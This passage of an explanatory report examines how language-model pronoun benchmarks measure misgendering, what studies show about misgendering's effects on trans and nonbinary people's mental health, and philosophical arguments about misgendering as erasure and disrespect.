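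*Voice or Stereotype?* (2026), an audit of five speech models in three languages, counts only "he" and "she", so it can't show how the models refer to nonbinary people. It also notes that the Mandarin words for "he" and "she" sound the same but are written differently. When one of the systems speaks Mandarin, separate transcription software may choose the written pronoun, so a caption can misgender someone even though the speech didn't.

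### Do the tests measure the right thing?

GPT-4o passed more than 95% of the MISGENDERED+ items, yet 26% of its meeting summaries in the Microsoft study contained gender mistakes. The range of languages in that study may explain part of the gap. The tasks also differ, because the model fills in a single word for each MISGENDERED+ item but writes many sentences for a summary.

A generation-based test examines the words a model uses when it writes freely. TANGO, from 2023, gives a model an opening such as "Casey is an American actor and they are known for their roles" and lets it continue. Software then finds the first pronoun in the continuation and checks whether it matches "they". MISGENDERED and RUFF are probability-based tests, which compare the probabilities a model assigns to fixed sentences.

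Subramonian and colleagues tested whether the two methods give the same results. They converted each test into the other kind to compare the methods on the same items. For MISGENDERED, they cut the text off before the gap and let the model continue. For TANGO, they took a continuation that a model had written and measured which pronoun the model gave the highest probability in it. Across six open models, the two methods conflicted on 20.2% of items overall and on 24.2% of those with "xe".

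Agreement on about 80% of items may sound good, but two completely unrelated tests can agree that often. Suppose a model passes 95% of the items in test A and 90% in test B, and passing one tells you nothing about passing the other. With 1,000 items, the expected results are:

| | Passes test B | Fails test B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes test A | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Fails test A | 45 | 5 | 50 |
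| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The model passes 855 of the 1,000 items in both tests and fails 5 in both, so the tests agree on 860 items, or 86%. They agree this often only because the model passes most items in each test. A correlation corrects for this. Its numerator is the product of the two agreement counts minus the product of the two disagreement counts, which is here 855 × 5 − 95 × 45 = 0. The correlation is therefore zero, and failing an item in test A doesn't make failing it in test B any more likely.

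The results for MISGENDERED were similar. Correlations between the two methods ranged from about −0.05 to 0.18, depending on the model and pronoun. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement. For TANGO, they ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. TANGO's correlations were higher partly because the conversion built its fixed sentences from the models' own continuations, so the two methods shared much of their text.

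The fixed-sentence tests can still be useful despite a correlation near zero. A model writing freely may, by chance, use "he" in one continuation and "xe" in the next, which lowers any correlation based on a single continuation. A test can also rank models in the right order without predicting individual errors. But a developer can't use MISGENDERED to predict which sentences will lead a model to misgender someone when it writes freely.

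Generation-based tests can also misjudge whether a model has misgendered someone. Two of the researchers read 2,400 continuations and compared their judgements with the software's. They agreed with each other on 96% of a shared sample, but for many of the models the software agreed with them less often. The software checks only the first pronoun, so it misses misgendering in a text that starts with "xe" and later switches to "he". It also doesn't identify what a pronoun refers to, and it once counted "them" as misgendering when the word referred to things rather than a person.

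The software also counts a text with no pronoun as correct, which raises the scores of models that avoid pronouns, as Llama-70B often did for people who use "xe". If a model wrote 100 short texts about people who use "xe", with "xe" in 10, a wrong pronoun in 30 and no pronoun in 60, the software would score it at 70%, even though only 10 of the 40 texts with a pronoun used the right one.

Counting pronouns also misses other gendered words. After reading that Elizabeth's pronouns were "he/him/his", one model wrote "Elizabeth is a girl". Another described Elizabeth as transgender, although the text hadn't said so. Such additions were much more common in MISGENDERED, which uses first names, than in RUFF, which uses occupations. Subramonian and colleagues don't treat every added word as misgendering, because some people would accept a word that others would reject.

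They recommend choosing a test that resembles the way people will use the model. Fixed sentences suit software that ranks existing texts, while a chatbot should be tested on text it writes. Having people read what the model writes gives better evidence about chatbots, but it is slow. These six models were also all open models, which may behave differently from commercial chatbots.

Neither method covers what happened to Helen Marsh. The chatbot switched from "she" to "he" partway through its answer, so software that checks only the first pronoun would have passed it. MISGENDERED, TANGO and RUFF also include the right pronoun in the prompt. The student only asked who Marsh was, so the model had to rely on its training text. To test for such cases, researchers could ask models about people who have changed their names, without giving their pronouns, and have someone read each answer in full.

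## What harm has been documented?

In most surveys, gender-diverse people who are misgendered more often, or who can use their own name and pronouns in fewer places, report more depression, anxiety or suicidal thoughts. Nearly all of these surveys used volunteers who responded only once, so they can't show how much of the distress misgendering caused. They also rarely distinguish written from spoken misgendering.

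### From a wrong word to distress

Minority stress is the theory that stigma adds stress to the lives of minorities and so worsens their health. The psychologist Ilan Meyer developed it in research on gay men, and others later applied it to transgender people. This stress comes on top of ordinary troubles such as debt or illness, and it persists because the social attitudes behind it do. Some of it comes from outside events, such as an insult or a lost job. The rest is internal, as when someone expects rejection or hides who they are to avoid it. Support from other people can lessen both.

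Suppose a colleague's email calls Helen Marsh "he". The email may hurt her. If colleagues misgender her often enough, she may start to brace herself before opening messages, stop correcting people and avoid telling new colleagues that she is transgender. She would then be under strain even on days when everyone gets her pronoun right. In theory, that strain could affect her health over months.

Researchers have proposed other ways that misgendering could harm mental health. *The association between microaggressions and mental health among UK trans people* (Wright, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) suggests that being called by the wrong pronoun makes people feel they don't belong, a feeling that one theory of suicide connects with self-harm and suicidal thoughts. *Every Time I Get Gendered Male, I Feel a Pain* (2020) reports that gender dysphoria, the distress people feel when their body or the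 way others see them doesn't match their gender, depends heavily on social context. It suggests treating dysphoria as one of the internal stressors.

Two small online studies, published together in 2015, measured how often people were misgendered and how stigmatised they felt when it happened. In the first, with 115 participants, misgendering was associated with more negative feelings, less sense of being authentic and lower self-esteem about appearance. It was also associated with a weaker and less coherent gender identity, although that identity mattered more to participants. The second study, with 134 participants, largely replicated these results. Misgendering was also associated with higher social self-esteem, which is hard to reconcile with a simple account of harm. Trans women, trans men and genderqueer people differed in how often they were misgendered but not reliably in how it affected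 them, though samples this small could easily miss a real difference.

### Chosen names

Russell, Pollitt and colleagues (2018), in *Chosen Name Use Is Linked to Reduced Depressive Symptoms*, studied 129 transgender and gender-nonconforming people aged 15 to 21, recruited in three American cities in 2011 and 2012. The main results come from the 74 who had chosen a new name. The researchers counted whether they could go by that name in each of four settings, which were at home, at school, at work and with friends. Each additional setting where they could use it was associated with a depression score 5.4 points lower, a score for suicidal thoughts 29% lower and a score for suicidal behaviour 56% lower. These figures allow for differences in age, ethnicity, social support and several other things.

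The percentages describe severity scores, which ran from 0 to 22, not the share of young people who attempted suicide. Even if the whole association were causal, using someone's name in one more place would not necessarily prevent 56% of attempts. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 74 people, and the data are compatible with anything from 22% to 75%.

Russell and colleagues conclude that using a chosen name "reduces mental health risks", but a survey that questions people only once cannot show this. For example, a depressed 17-year-old trans boy might have parents and teachers who call him by his old name. The name may be making him depressed. But his parents may also shout at him and keep him from his friends, in which case the name is only one sign of a hostile home. Or he may be too depressed to ask the school to change its register. His survey answers would be the same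 in each case.

The researchers partly addressed this problem by adjusting for answers to 60 questions about support from parents, friends, classmates, teachers and the school. If hostile parents were the whole explanation, the association should have shrunk a lot once they accounted for parental support. But no questionnaire covers everything a hostile parent does, and the adjustment can't rule out that depression came first.

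Other studies found no benefit from social transition. *Is Social Gender Transition Associated with Mental Health Status* examined 357 children and adolescents referred to a clinic for gender dysphoria. Those who had changed their name were about as likely as the others to have a mood or anxiety disorder or to have attempted suicide. *Mental health and wellbeing outcomes* examined trans young people in Australia. Those who had affirmed their gender socially were no less distressed than those who hadn't, but those who had affirmed it legally or medically were less distressed.

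These results conflict less than they seem to. The clinic study compared patients who had changed their name with patients who hadn't, some of whom may not have wanted to. Russell and colleagues looked only at people who had chosen a name and asked how widely they could use it. Dylan has chosen a name, but hardly anyone uses it. Minority stress theory predicts distress from how other people treat him, so Russell and colleagues' study is the better test of the theory, though its sample was much smaller.

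### Pronouns and other slights

Wright and colleagues surveyed trans adults in the United Kingdom between September 2021 and September 2022, recruiting through social media and trans charities. They asked about five kinds of microaggressions, which are brief everyday slights, deliberate or not: misuse of pronouns, denial of someone's gender identity, intrusive questions about the body, visible discomfort, and denial that transphobia exists. Of the 574 people who gave complete answers, 95% had been called by a wrong pronoun at some point, making this the most common of the five.

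The table shows how each outcome changed when a person's score for misuse of pronouns was one standard deviation higher. A standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary between people. The last column adjusts for the other four kinds of slight and for age, disability, stage of transition and other personal characteristics.

| Outcome | Misuse of pronouns alone | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
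| Depression score (0 to 27) | 1.18 points higher | 0.13 points higher |
| Anxiety score (0 to 21) | 1.05 points higher | 0.16 points higher |
| Suicidal thoughts, ever | Odds 1.90 times as high | Odds 1.49 times as high |
| Self-harm without suicidal intent, ever | Odds 1.79 times as high | Odds 1.46 times as high |
| Suicide attempt, ever | Odds 1.37 times as high | Odds 1.13 times as high |

After adjustment, only the links with suicidal thoughts and self-harm were statistically significant. The links with depression and anxiety almost disappeared.

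Odds ratios can make a difference look bigger than it is when an outcome is common, and 91.5% of participants in this survey had had suicidal thoughts at some time. If 90% of a group have had such thoughts, the odds are 90 to 10, or 9. Multiplying those odds by 1.49 gives 13.4, which corresponds to 93%. The 91.5% figure is probably inflated, because people in poor mental health may have been keener to answer a survey about it.

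A more serious problem is timing, because respondents reported misgendering, self-harm and suicidal thoughts over their whole lifetimes. Someone who harmed herself at 15 and came out at 25 could have been misgendered for the first time ten years after the self-harm, and she would still add to the association. Wright and colleagues also ran 25 adjusted tests, one for each combination of slight and outcome. Five were significant, when about one would be expected to be by chance alone. They describe these results as exploratory.

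In the survey, misuse of pronouns was no longer linked with depression after adjusting for denial of identity. This doesn't show that wrong pronouns are harmless, because the adjustment tests only whether pronouns matter beyond everything else that tends to come with them. A father who says his daughter "will never be a woman" and calls her "he" adds to her scores for both denial of identity and misuse of pronouns, and both are misgendering by the definition used here.

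*Minority stressors and their associations with severe psychological distress among gender-diverse people* seems to show the opposite. It combined two surveys with 363 participants, whose average age was 22, and compared family rejection, threats of harm and identity invalidation, which includes misgendering. Each was linked to distress on its own, but only identity invalidation was still linked to it after adjustment. The results varied between gender groups. This study compared a broad category that included misgendering with rejection and threats, while the British survey separated pronouns from closely related slights. Both studies can be right if the harm comes from having one's gender denied and a pronoun is one of several ways to deny it.

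### Pronouns at home, at school and with friends

*Patterns of Pronoun Affirmation Across Social Contexts* (Garcia, Toomey and Abreu, 2026) surveyed 319 trans and nonbinary people aged 13 to 22 from a paid online panel in the United States in spring 2022. Almost all (95%) said they could go by their chosen pronouns with friends, about two-thirds at school, 41% at home and 19% with extended family.

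The researchers then used a statistical method that sorts people with similar patterns of answers into groups. It produced three.

| Where they could mostly use their pronouns | People | Average depression score (1 to 5) | Suicidal thoughts in the past year | Suicide attempt in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With friends only | 87 | 3.61 | 76% | 30% |
| With friends and at school | 178 | 3.00 | 63% | 19% |
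| Almost everywhere, including with family | 54 | 2.79 | 39% | 22% |

The gap in suicidal thoughts is large and remained after adjusting for age, disability, ethnicity and other characteristics. The groups didn't differ reliably in suicide attempts, but only 12 people in the last group reported one, so the study could have missed a real difference. Garcia and colleagues call the effects small to moderate. Their whole model, including disability and the other characteristics, accounted for about 11% of the variation in depression scores.

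In a single analysis of all the settings, most of the associations disappeared. Only pronoun use at home still predicted depression, and only pronoun use at in-person school still predicted suicidal thoughts. The analysis included just 213 people, and someone whose teachers use the right pronoun usually has friends who do too, so it is weak evidence about which setting matters most.

The pattern resembles the one Russell and colleagues found with names about ten years earlier, even though the two studies recruited participants differently. The earlier result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to its 74 participants. The similarity doesn't resolve Dylan's case, because both studies asked people only once, and both asked whether they were "able to" use their name or pronouns. Someone who hasn't told their grandparents may answer "no" even if the grandparents haven't refused anything. Unlike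 Russell's team, Garcia and colleagues didn't adjust for social support, so their result for pronouns may partly reflect having a supportive family.

### Following the same people over time

Measuring the same person repeatedly could settle some of this. If Marsh records each evening whether anyone misgendered her and how she feels, researchers can compare her bad days with her good ones. Her upbringing, income and general health barely change from day to day, so they can't explain the difference. If her mood usually falls after she is misgendered and not before, that also helps to establish which came first.

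Little of the research on misgendering works like this. Wright and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 39 trans people in the United Kingdom kept diaries for ten days. People whose gender identity was denied more often had more depressive symptoms, and those who were more often told that transphobia doesn't exist were more anxious. The diary study covered the same five kinds of slight, but Wright and colleagues don't mention a link for misuse of pronouns. With only 39 people, the study could have missed a modest effect.

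Researchers have asked broader questions in larger diary projects. For *Sexual and Gender Identity-Based Microaggressions*, young people in the Netherlands described each day's experiences in their own words, and two coders sorted the answers into 16 types. The question was about remarks on "one's sexual orientation", so someone whose teacher had used the wrong pronoun might not have thought to mention it. For *Qualitative development of the daily identity‐related stress and resilience model*, LGBTQ+ young people in the southeastern United States wrote about one negative and one positive event each night. The researchers studied what the entries described and did not estimate how any particular kind of event affected mood.

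### Children and social transition

When a child starts to live as a different gender, adults have to decide which name and pronouns to use. Changing them is part of social transition, which can also include new clothes and a new haircut. Some clinicians think letting the child lead is important for the child's mental health. Others see social transition as an intervention in itself, which might make gender dysphoria more likely to persist past puberty and lead to medical treatment the child would not otherwise have sought.

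*Impact of social transition in relation to gender for children and adolescents* (Hall, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the research published up to April 2022. NHS England, which runs the English health service, paid for the review to inform the Cass Review, an independent review of gender services for children. Only 11 studies qualified. They scored between 1.5 and 5 out of 8 for quality, mainly because they relied on volunteers or clinic patients who don't represent gender-diverse children in general. None followed children over time with a suitable comparison group to see how social transition affected their mental health.

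The studies of younger children mostly found no difference in mental health, but what this means depends on whom the children were compared with. Three studies compared American children who had transitioned with siblings, other children or national averages. They found similar levels of depression, though parents often reported somewhat more anxiety. Supporters can take the depression result as encouraging, because gender-diverse young people usually have worse mental health than average. But most of these children had supportive parents and many came from well-off families, which could also explain the result. Studies that compared children who had transitioned with gender-diverse children who had not also found little difference, which gives no sign that transitioning helped.

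Results for adolescents were mixed. The review includes the study by Russell and colleagues, and a Brazilian one in which adolescents who preferred a different name had fewer symptoms of depression but more distress about gender. In a third study, transgender adults who had transitioned as adolescents were more likely to report that they had ever attempted suicide, and that they had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, than those who had transitioned as adults. These were the only clear differences across six measures of suicidality. Hall and colleagues conclude that there is no robust evidence of either benefit or harm.

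Later reviews differ on this evidence. *Rapid Review of Gender-Affirming Healthcare for Children and Adolescents*, written for South Africa, describes a review of 11 studies, apparently Hall's. It says the review found strong evidence that using chosen names protects adolescents, and that no study reported harm from social transition. It attributes the bad outcomes to stigma, such as harassment at school. *Implications of the Cass Review for health policy governing gender medicine*, about Australia, accepts the view that the evidence for social transition is weak. *The impact of policy and practice in education settings* reports that few studies have evaluated particular school policies, but that affirming approaches may improve pupils' wellbeing.

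If the South African review is referring to Hall's review, it overstates the case for chosen names, which rests on two cross-sectional studies. Stigma is a reasonable explanation for the bad outcomes, but those studies didn't test it. A lack of good evidence for a benefit also doesn't show that using a child's old name is harmless. Better measurement would help both sides, since most studies ignore how complex social transition is, according to *Operationalising social transition in trans and gender diverse youth*. A child who has only changed pronouns may therefore be counted with one who has changed every aspect of their social presentation.

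The dispute also has limited relevance to adults. Clinicians worry that a new name could influence how a child's identity develops. Nobody makes that argument about Marsh, who changed her name at 34, so the weak evidence about eight-year-olds is of little use in judging whether being called "Mr Marsh" hurts her.

### Written names on documents

The largest study of written names, *Gender-concordant identity documents and mental health among transgender adults in the USA*, analysed answers from 22,286 people who lived in a gender other than the one assigned at birth. Their average distress, on a scale from 0 to 24, was 7.0 when all their documents had their preferred name and gender, 9.7 when only some did and 12.2 when none did. The association remained after adjusting for poverty, education, family support, medical transition and years spent living in their gender.

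*Legal gender marker and name change* had similar results for passports and driving licences. People who had changed these documents had better mental health and were less upset by mistreatment related to their gender. In the Australian study of young people, legal affirmation was the kind of affirmation most strongly linked to lower distress.

These findings are probably the nearest thing to large-scale evidence about written misgendering, but they also involve how people react to the documents. Marsh would have to show a licence that says "Peter" to bank clerks, landlords and police officers, who might then call her "sir", refuse to serve her or become hostile. In *Risk factors to mental health challenges among the LGBTI+ community in Gaborone*, a transgender woman in Botswana complained that people kept using the names on her identity card and that she could hardly object, because they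 were official. The card gave others a reason to misgender her aloud. The distress linked to documents may come mostly from such encounters, which a wrong name in an old newspaper article would cause less often.

### Outing and withdrawal

A written deadname can harm someone who never sees it, because it can out them to other readers who then treat them badly. Russell and colleagues point out that young people whose name doesn't seem to match their appearance risk being outed, and then discriminated against or attacked. If a landlord finds "Peter Marsh" in a journal's index and turns down Marsh's application, Marsh loses the flat even if she never learns why.

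Being referred to correctly doesn't remove the danger of harassment. In one of the studies reviewed by Hall and colleagues, adults who had transitioned as children were more likely to have been harassed at school for being thought transgender than those who transitioned as adults. The comparison didn't adjust for other differences between the groups, but a plausible explanation is that classmates knew about the childhood transitions.

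People may also withdraw to avoid being misgendered. Some participants in the Botswana interviews hid their identity for this reason, and they said health workers were among those who used the wrong pronouns. One said that "nothing hurts like being misgendered". Interviews like these show that some people withdraw, but not how many. A patient whose clinic keeps sending letters to "Mr P. Marsh" might start skipping appointments. Russell and colleagues, Wright and colleagues and Garcia and colleagues measured symptoms, not use of services, so their results can't show how often that happens.

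### What people say about language software

For their 2021 paper, Dev and colleagues also surveyed nonbinary people familiar with AI about the harms of English-language software in tasks such as translation and coreference resolution. Their answers help identify ways software could hurt people, including ones that developers hadn't thought of. The answers don't show how often these harms occur or how severe they are, and people who know the technology well may notice problems that other users would miss.

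For *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), Gaba, Wall and colleagues interviewed 25 people about ChatGPT, nine of them nonbinary or transgender. They had ChatGPT write stories about a man, a woman, a nonbinary person or just "a person" doing something such as buying a car, and showed each participant a selection. The stories came from the free version available in February 2024, which is now very old.

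In 40 stories about nonbinary characters, ChatGPT always used the correct pronoun, "they", but the stories still did representational harm, which is harm done by how a system portrays people. Thirteen of them made coping with misgendering one of the character's challenges, and many others were also mainly about gender. Nonbinary and transgender participants called the portrayals condescending and stereotyped. One said the stories turned a person into "an object of struggle".

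ChatGPT is reported to have misgendered only one participant while they were using it, by repeatedly replacing their androgynous name with women's names. The interviews are therefore much better evidence about stereotypes than about misgendering.

The researchers also asked participants how far they trusted such programs, before and after the interview. Men trusted them most. Nonbinary and transgender participants trusted the programs' competence more than women did, but trusted their ethics as little as women did. Trust fell after the interviews, perhaps because participants had just spent an hour discussing bias, or because they guessed what the researchers expected. These results don't show that being misgendered makes people trust a chatbot less, because the researchers didn't compare people who had been misgendered with people who hadn't.

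### Do the findings apply to writing, and to machines?

Health researchers have usually asked about misgendering broadly, though people often describe their findings as evidence about the face-to-face kind. Wright and colleagues asked whether people had experienced misuse of pronouns, which can happen as easily in a text message as in a shop. Some of the misgendering in their survey was probably written, but nobody can tell how much, or whether it was linked to distress as strongly as the rest.

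Garcia and colleagues asked students about pronoun use in online and in-person school separately and found nearly the same associations with mental health for both. Similar results were almost inevitable because most students gave the same answer for both settings. The finding therefore gives little support to the researchers' suggestion that the type of school setting may matter less than whether a school uses the right pronouns at all. Online lessons also include video calls, so the online results don't isolate misgendering in writing.

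Buckingham, Tollit and colleagues surveyed 482 patients aged 8 to 17 at an Australian clinic for *Social transition in young trans people accessing gender-affirming care* (2025), and they too treated online life as a separate setting. Among the patients, 90% had changed their name or wanted to, and 94% had changed their pronouns or wanted to. If researchers also measured distress separately for each setting, they could compare people who are called by the right name online but not at home with people who are called by it at home but not online.

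Until then, the case for applying the findings to writing depends on who wrote the words and who reads them. If Dylan's mother texts him using his old name, the text probably hurts about as much as hearing her say it, because it comes from the same person and means the same thing. Councillor Webb's post about Marsh resembles an insult from a stranger in the street, except that thousands of people can read it and she can reread it. The findings apply least well to a citation that Marsh never sees. It can still out her, but it can't make her feel rejected. Whether it wrongs her anyway is a moral question that researchers can't answer by surveying people's distress.

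The minority stress account is harder to apply to machines, because it holds that a wrong pronoun hurts partly through what it reveals about other people's attitudes. A chatbot that calls Marsh "he" doesn't despise her, and if she knows this, she may dismiss the mistake as a glitch. But she may also take it as a sign that the company never considered people like her. She can't shame a chatbot into doing better, and it may make the same mistake with everyone who asks about her.

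The 2023 survey of X users suggests that people mind when a platform guesses their gender wrong. But people can object to a label without being distressed by it, and the survey didn't compare the software with a person who made the same mistake.

An experiment could compare the effects of being misgendered by a person and by a program. Researchers could show volunteers a short profile of themselves with one wrong pronoun, tell half of them that a person wrote it and the other half that a program did, and measure their mood before and after. The volunteers would have to agree beforehand to read something that might upset them, and the researchers would have to explain any deception afterwards. Because the experiment would test only a single wrong pronoun, it would also reveal little about the effect of hundreds over several years, which is what minority stress theory is about.

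## Is misgendering a form of identity erasure?

Some misgendering is erasure, but a wrong pronoun doesn't always erase someone's identity. Hossain and colleagues call misgendering "both a factual inaccuracy and a toxic act of identity erasure". This description combines three claims, that the words are false, that they are abusive and that they hide who someone is. Any of these can be true of a text when the others aren't.

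Identity erasure is the denial, omission or obscuring of a person's or group's identity. The term isn't meant literally, since erasure affects what other people read and believe. After Councillor Webb posts "Marsh is a man", Helen Marsh still sees herself as a woman, but someone who knows her only from that post will take her for a man.

### Harm done by a portrayal

Researchers who study bias in software often use a distinction that Solon Barocas and colleagues drew in 2017. An allocational harm is the loss of something, such as a job, a loan or medical care. A representational harm comes from how a system portrays people or fails to portray them, even if they lose nothing else.

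One fault can cause both a representational harm and the loss of an opportunity. In *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, 19 nonbinary people tried three language tools and described what could go wrong. One tool, which picks out people's names in a text, didn't recognise "A Boyd" as a person, which is a representational harm. If an employer's software then discards Boyd's application because it can't find a name on it, Boyd also loses the chance of a job. Respondents also imagined a translated medical record that used masculine words for a nonbinary patient, leading a doctor to prescribe a drug without asking about pregnancy.

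The word "erasure" has a longer history outside computing, in fields such as linguistics, gender studies and Indigenous studies. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, give the example of an Olympic diver who announced in 2013 that he was dating a man and added that he still fancied girls. Most of the newspaper reports examined in one British study called him gay, and the researchers argued that this erased his bisexuality. The newspapers had replaced the right label with a wrong one rather than leaving it out, and a wrong pronoun also replaces the right one.

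Dev and colleagues were among the first in language technology to use the term, in 2021. They used it to mean both obscuring nonbinary identities and spreading stereotypes about nonbinary people. One of their examples was Genderify, a service that guessed from a name, email address or username whether someone was a man or a woman, with no option for anyone else. Later papers applied the idea to countries that seldom appear in language models' output and to cultures that the output oversimplifies.

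Liu and colleagues searched for papers up to May 2025 and found nine in the field that defined or measured erasure. Some defined it very broadly, for example as "the lack of adequate representation of members of a particular social group". A researcher can't use that definition to tell whether a single biography erases anyone.

### A definition in six parts

In June 2026 Liu and colleagues proposed a definition of erasure with six components that a researcher must fill in for each case. Put simply, a text erases someone or something if it plays them down, given what it was meant to convey, and if another version would do less to repeat a harmful pattern.

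Noor Vance is nonbinary. Suppose their employer's website reads, "Noor Vance uses they/them pronouns. They joined in 2019 and designed the flood maps for three river towns." A conference organiser asks a chatbot to turn this into a short biography, and it writes, "Noor Vance joined in 2019. She designed the flood maps for three river towns."

| Component | What the researcher has to specify | In Vance's biography |
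|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what the text may erase | Vance's identity as a nonbinary person |
| Object of analysis | Where to look for the erasure | The chatbot's two sentences |
| Background conditions | Social or historical patterns that the text ought not to repeat | People have long treated everyone as a man or a woman and ignored anyone who is neither |
| Base knowledge | What the text should reflect | The website, including Vance's pronouns |
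| Alternative | A version that repeats the pattern less | "They designed the flood maps for three river towns" |
| De-emphasis | How the text plays the target down, compared with the alternative | "She" replaces "they", so readers will assume that Vance is a woman |

The moral judgement comes from the background conditions. Without them, the comparison would show only that one biography has "she" where the other has "they". The alternative counts as better only because it repeats the bad pattern less, so choosing it adds no further moral judgement.

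A critic who believes that everyone is either a man or a woman will reject that entry in the table. This critic will think that calling Vance "she" does not continue an injustice, that "they" is no better, and that the chatbot has not erased anything. The critic can still agree about what is written on the website and what the chatbot wrote.

People can also disagree about the base knowledge. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people expect different things of the same task. For example, an organiser who wanted only a career history might not expect it to convey Vance's gender. That is a weak defence here, because the chatbot did convey a gender that the website had not given.

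Suppose the chatbot had written, "Noor Vance joined in 2019 and designed the flood maps for three river towns." This doesn't misgender Vance, but readers no longer learn that Vance uses "they". It would be odd to call this erasure if the conference programme gives nobody's pronouns, but much more plausible if it gives everyone's except Vance's.

Suppose a local newspaper calls Councillor Webb, a man, "she" because of a typing error. The newspaper has misgendered him, but there is no history of people refusing to accept that men like Webb are men. Without such background conditions, the error isn't erasure. It could become erasure if the newspaper did it every week to mock him, because Liu and colleagues allow for a harmful pattern that affects only one person.

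They also write that misgendering may be erasure because it erases the individual's gender identity and because it makes transgender and nonbinary people in general seem invisible or illegitimate. The first reason alone would make even Webb's typing error an erasure. The six-part definition is stricter, and it is more useful because it explains why the mistake about Vance is more serious than the one about Webb.

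Most of the nine earlier papers look for erasure in patterns across many outputs, for example by counting how often a model recommends each country to travellers. Liu and colleagues encourage researchers to consider whether a single output can sometimes show erasure. Vance's biography is a good candidate for this, because anyone can compare it with the website.

### Does erasure feed itself?

Dev and colleagues hypothesize that erasure works in a cycle. Language software learns from text that is overwhelmingly about men and women, and it reproduces the misgendering and erasure in that text. They propose that people treat its output as a source of truth. Writers and other language models then absorb these ideas and portray nonbinary characters as stereotypes or leave them out, which adds to the erasure and continues the cycle.

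The best-supported claim is that software reproduces the gaps in its training text. In the English Wikipedia of March 2021, Dev and colleagues counted more than 15 million uses of "he", 4.8 million of "she" and about 4,500 of "xe", most of them the name of an organisation. They then looked at GloVe, an older method that represents each word as a list of numbers and gives similar numbers to words used in similar ways. The words closest to "he" included "his" and "man". Those closest to "xe" were fragments such as "xa" and "gtx", so GloVe had learned nothing useful about "xe" as a pronoun. The words closest to "transman" included "dishonest" and "careless", while those closest to "man" included "good" and "great".

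BERT, an early language model from Google, had a similar problem. When a sentence contained "his", BERT predicted "he" for the next sentence 86% of the time. After "their" it predicted "they" 52% of the time, and after "xir" it never predicted "xe". Both GloVe and BERT are old, but Ovalle and colleagues later had success with further training on neopronouns, which also suggests that the scarcity of neopronouns in training data is part of the cause.

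The rest of the cycle has much less support. Dev and colleagues cite earlier scholarship for the claim that people treat software's output as truth, but don't test it. Many people do rely on chatbots for facts, but a reader who believes a biography that calls Vance "she" will be wrong about Vance and may not think differently about nonbinary people in general.

Gaba and colleagues' interviews provide some evidence about stereotypes, because ChatGPT often made a nonbinary character's gender the main subject of the story. A model can therefore portray people in the way the hypothesis describes, but the interviews don't show that novelists copy such portrayals or that the model learned them from another model's output.

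To test the whole cycle, researchers could give writers a draft that calls a nonbinary character either "she" or "they", count how many writers keep the pronoun, and train a series of models on the results. So far, neopronoun scores have gone against the cycle's prediction by rising between the 2023 and 2025 tests. Those tests don't measure how often models include nonbinary people without being asked, but the rise suggests that developers can improve a model even if the text it learns from stays lopsided.

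### A person's authority over their own gender

The journal article that praises "his method" may wrong Marsh even if she never sees it, depending on why misgendering is wrong.

*Misgendering and Its Moral Contestability* (Kapusta, 2016) discusses a fictional trans woman called Laura. She is about 55 and takes hormones, her doctors have advised against surgery, and most people who meet her see her as a man. At a prostate examination, the doctor calls her a man because he defines men as people with bodies like hers.

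The doctor knows more about anatomy than Laura does, and people usually defer to experts about technical terms. Kapusta argues that they needn't when the expert's term harms or oppresses the people it describes. Psychiatrists once classified homosexuality as a mental disorder, and gay people were right to object even though most of them had no medical training. When Laura says "Don't call me a man", she is making an ethical claim about who she is, not disputing that she has a prostate. Her authority over who she is overrides the doctor's usage, and he can discuss her prostate in other words.

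Kapusta calls such uses of gender terms "morally contestable", meaning that people can challenge them on ethical or political grounds no matter how well the speaker knows English or medicine. The challenge rests on the harm misgendering can do. Repeated slights can affect a person psychologically, and the person may have trouble with officials and employers. Misgendering can also undermine self-respect, which here means a person's belief that their plans for their own life are worth pursuing. It can also exclude people from shaping the words society uses to describe them, which makes their experience harder for others to understand.

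Philosophers call that last harm a form of epistemic injustice, which wrongs someone as a person who knows things. In *Misgendering As Epistemic Injustice*, Argyriou (2021) applies the idea to reports, surveys and assessments, which often offer only "man" or "woman". If Vance has to tick "woman" to submit a form, the published results will count Vance as a woman and won't show that the question didn't fit.

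Kapusta deliberately leaves open whether Laura is a woman, so facts about Laura's body can't refute the argument. But a word can be contestable without being wrong. The paper assumes that misgendering causes at least one of these harms. One person's good reason to object to a word may also conflict with another person's good reason to use it. The doctor loses nothing by saying "your prostate", but someone who sincerely believes that Laura is not a woman gives something up by having to call her one.

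### Disrespect without distress

In *He/She/They/Ze*, Dembroff and Wodak give four reasons why calling a trans woman "he" is wrong. It expresses disrespect for her and for other trans women by communicating that she is a man. It implies that people may keep her out of things meant for women, such as a changing room or a scholarship. It makes her behaviour harder to interpret. For example, if she stops shaving her legs, anyone who takes her for a man won't see that she is breaking a convention for women. Finally, each use strengthens the habits of thought behind the other three problems. They therefore think that even muttering the wrong pronoun when nobody is listening is bad, though much less bad than publishing it.

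They then argue that calling a nonbinary person "she" or "he" is wrong for much the same reasons. The point about access needs some adjustment, because few places provide anything specifically for nonbinary people. Calling Vance "she" suggests instead that Vance should fit into what already exists for women, and that nobody needs to provide anything else.

On this account, "his method" wrongs Marsh because of what it communicates to readers, even if she feels no distress and the writer intends no disrespect. Similarly, if Webb tells a meeting that Marsh invented her data, he wrongs her even if she never hears about it. But Webb wrongs her partly because his accusation is false, and some critics deny that "his" conveys anything false about her.

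Dembroff and Wodak reply that what matters is a pronoun's social and psychological effects, not its accuracy about someone's body, and that a person's chromosomes don't make those effects acceptable. They say misgendering is wrong because it denies a person's gender identity, and they quote the philosopher Talia Bettcher, who describes this as "the erasure of a person's gender identity through an opposing categorization". Bettcher's sense of "erasure" is narrower than the one in Liu and colleagues' definition. It includes calling Vance "she" but not leaving out Vance's pronouns, because an omission doesn't put Vance in any category.

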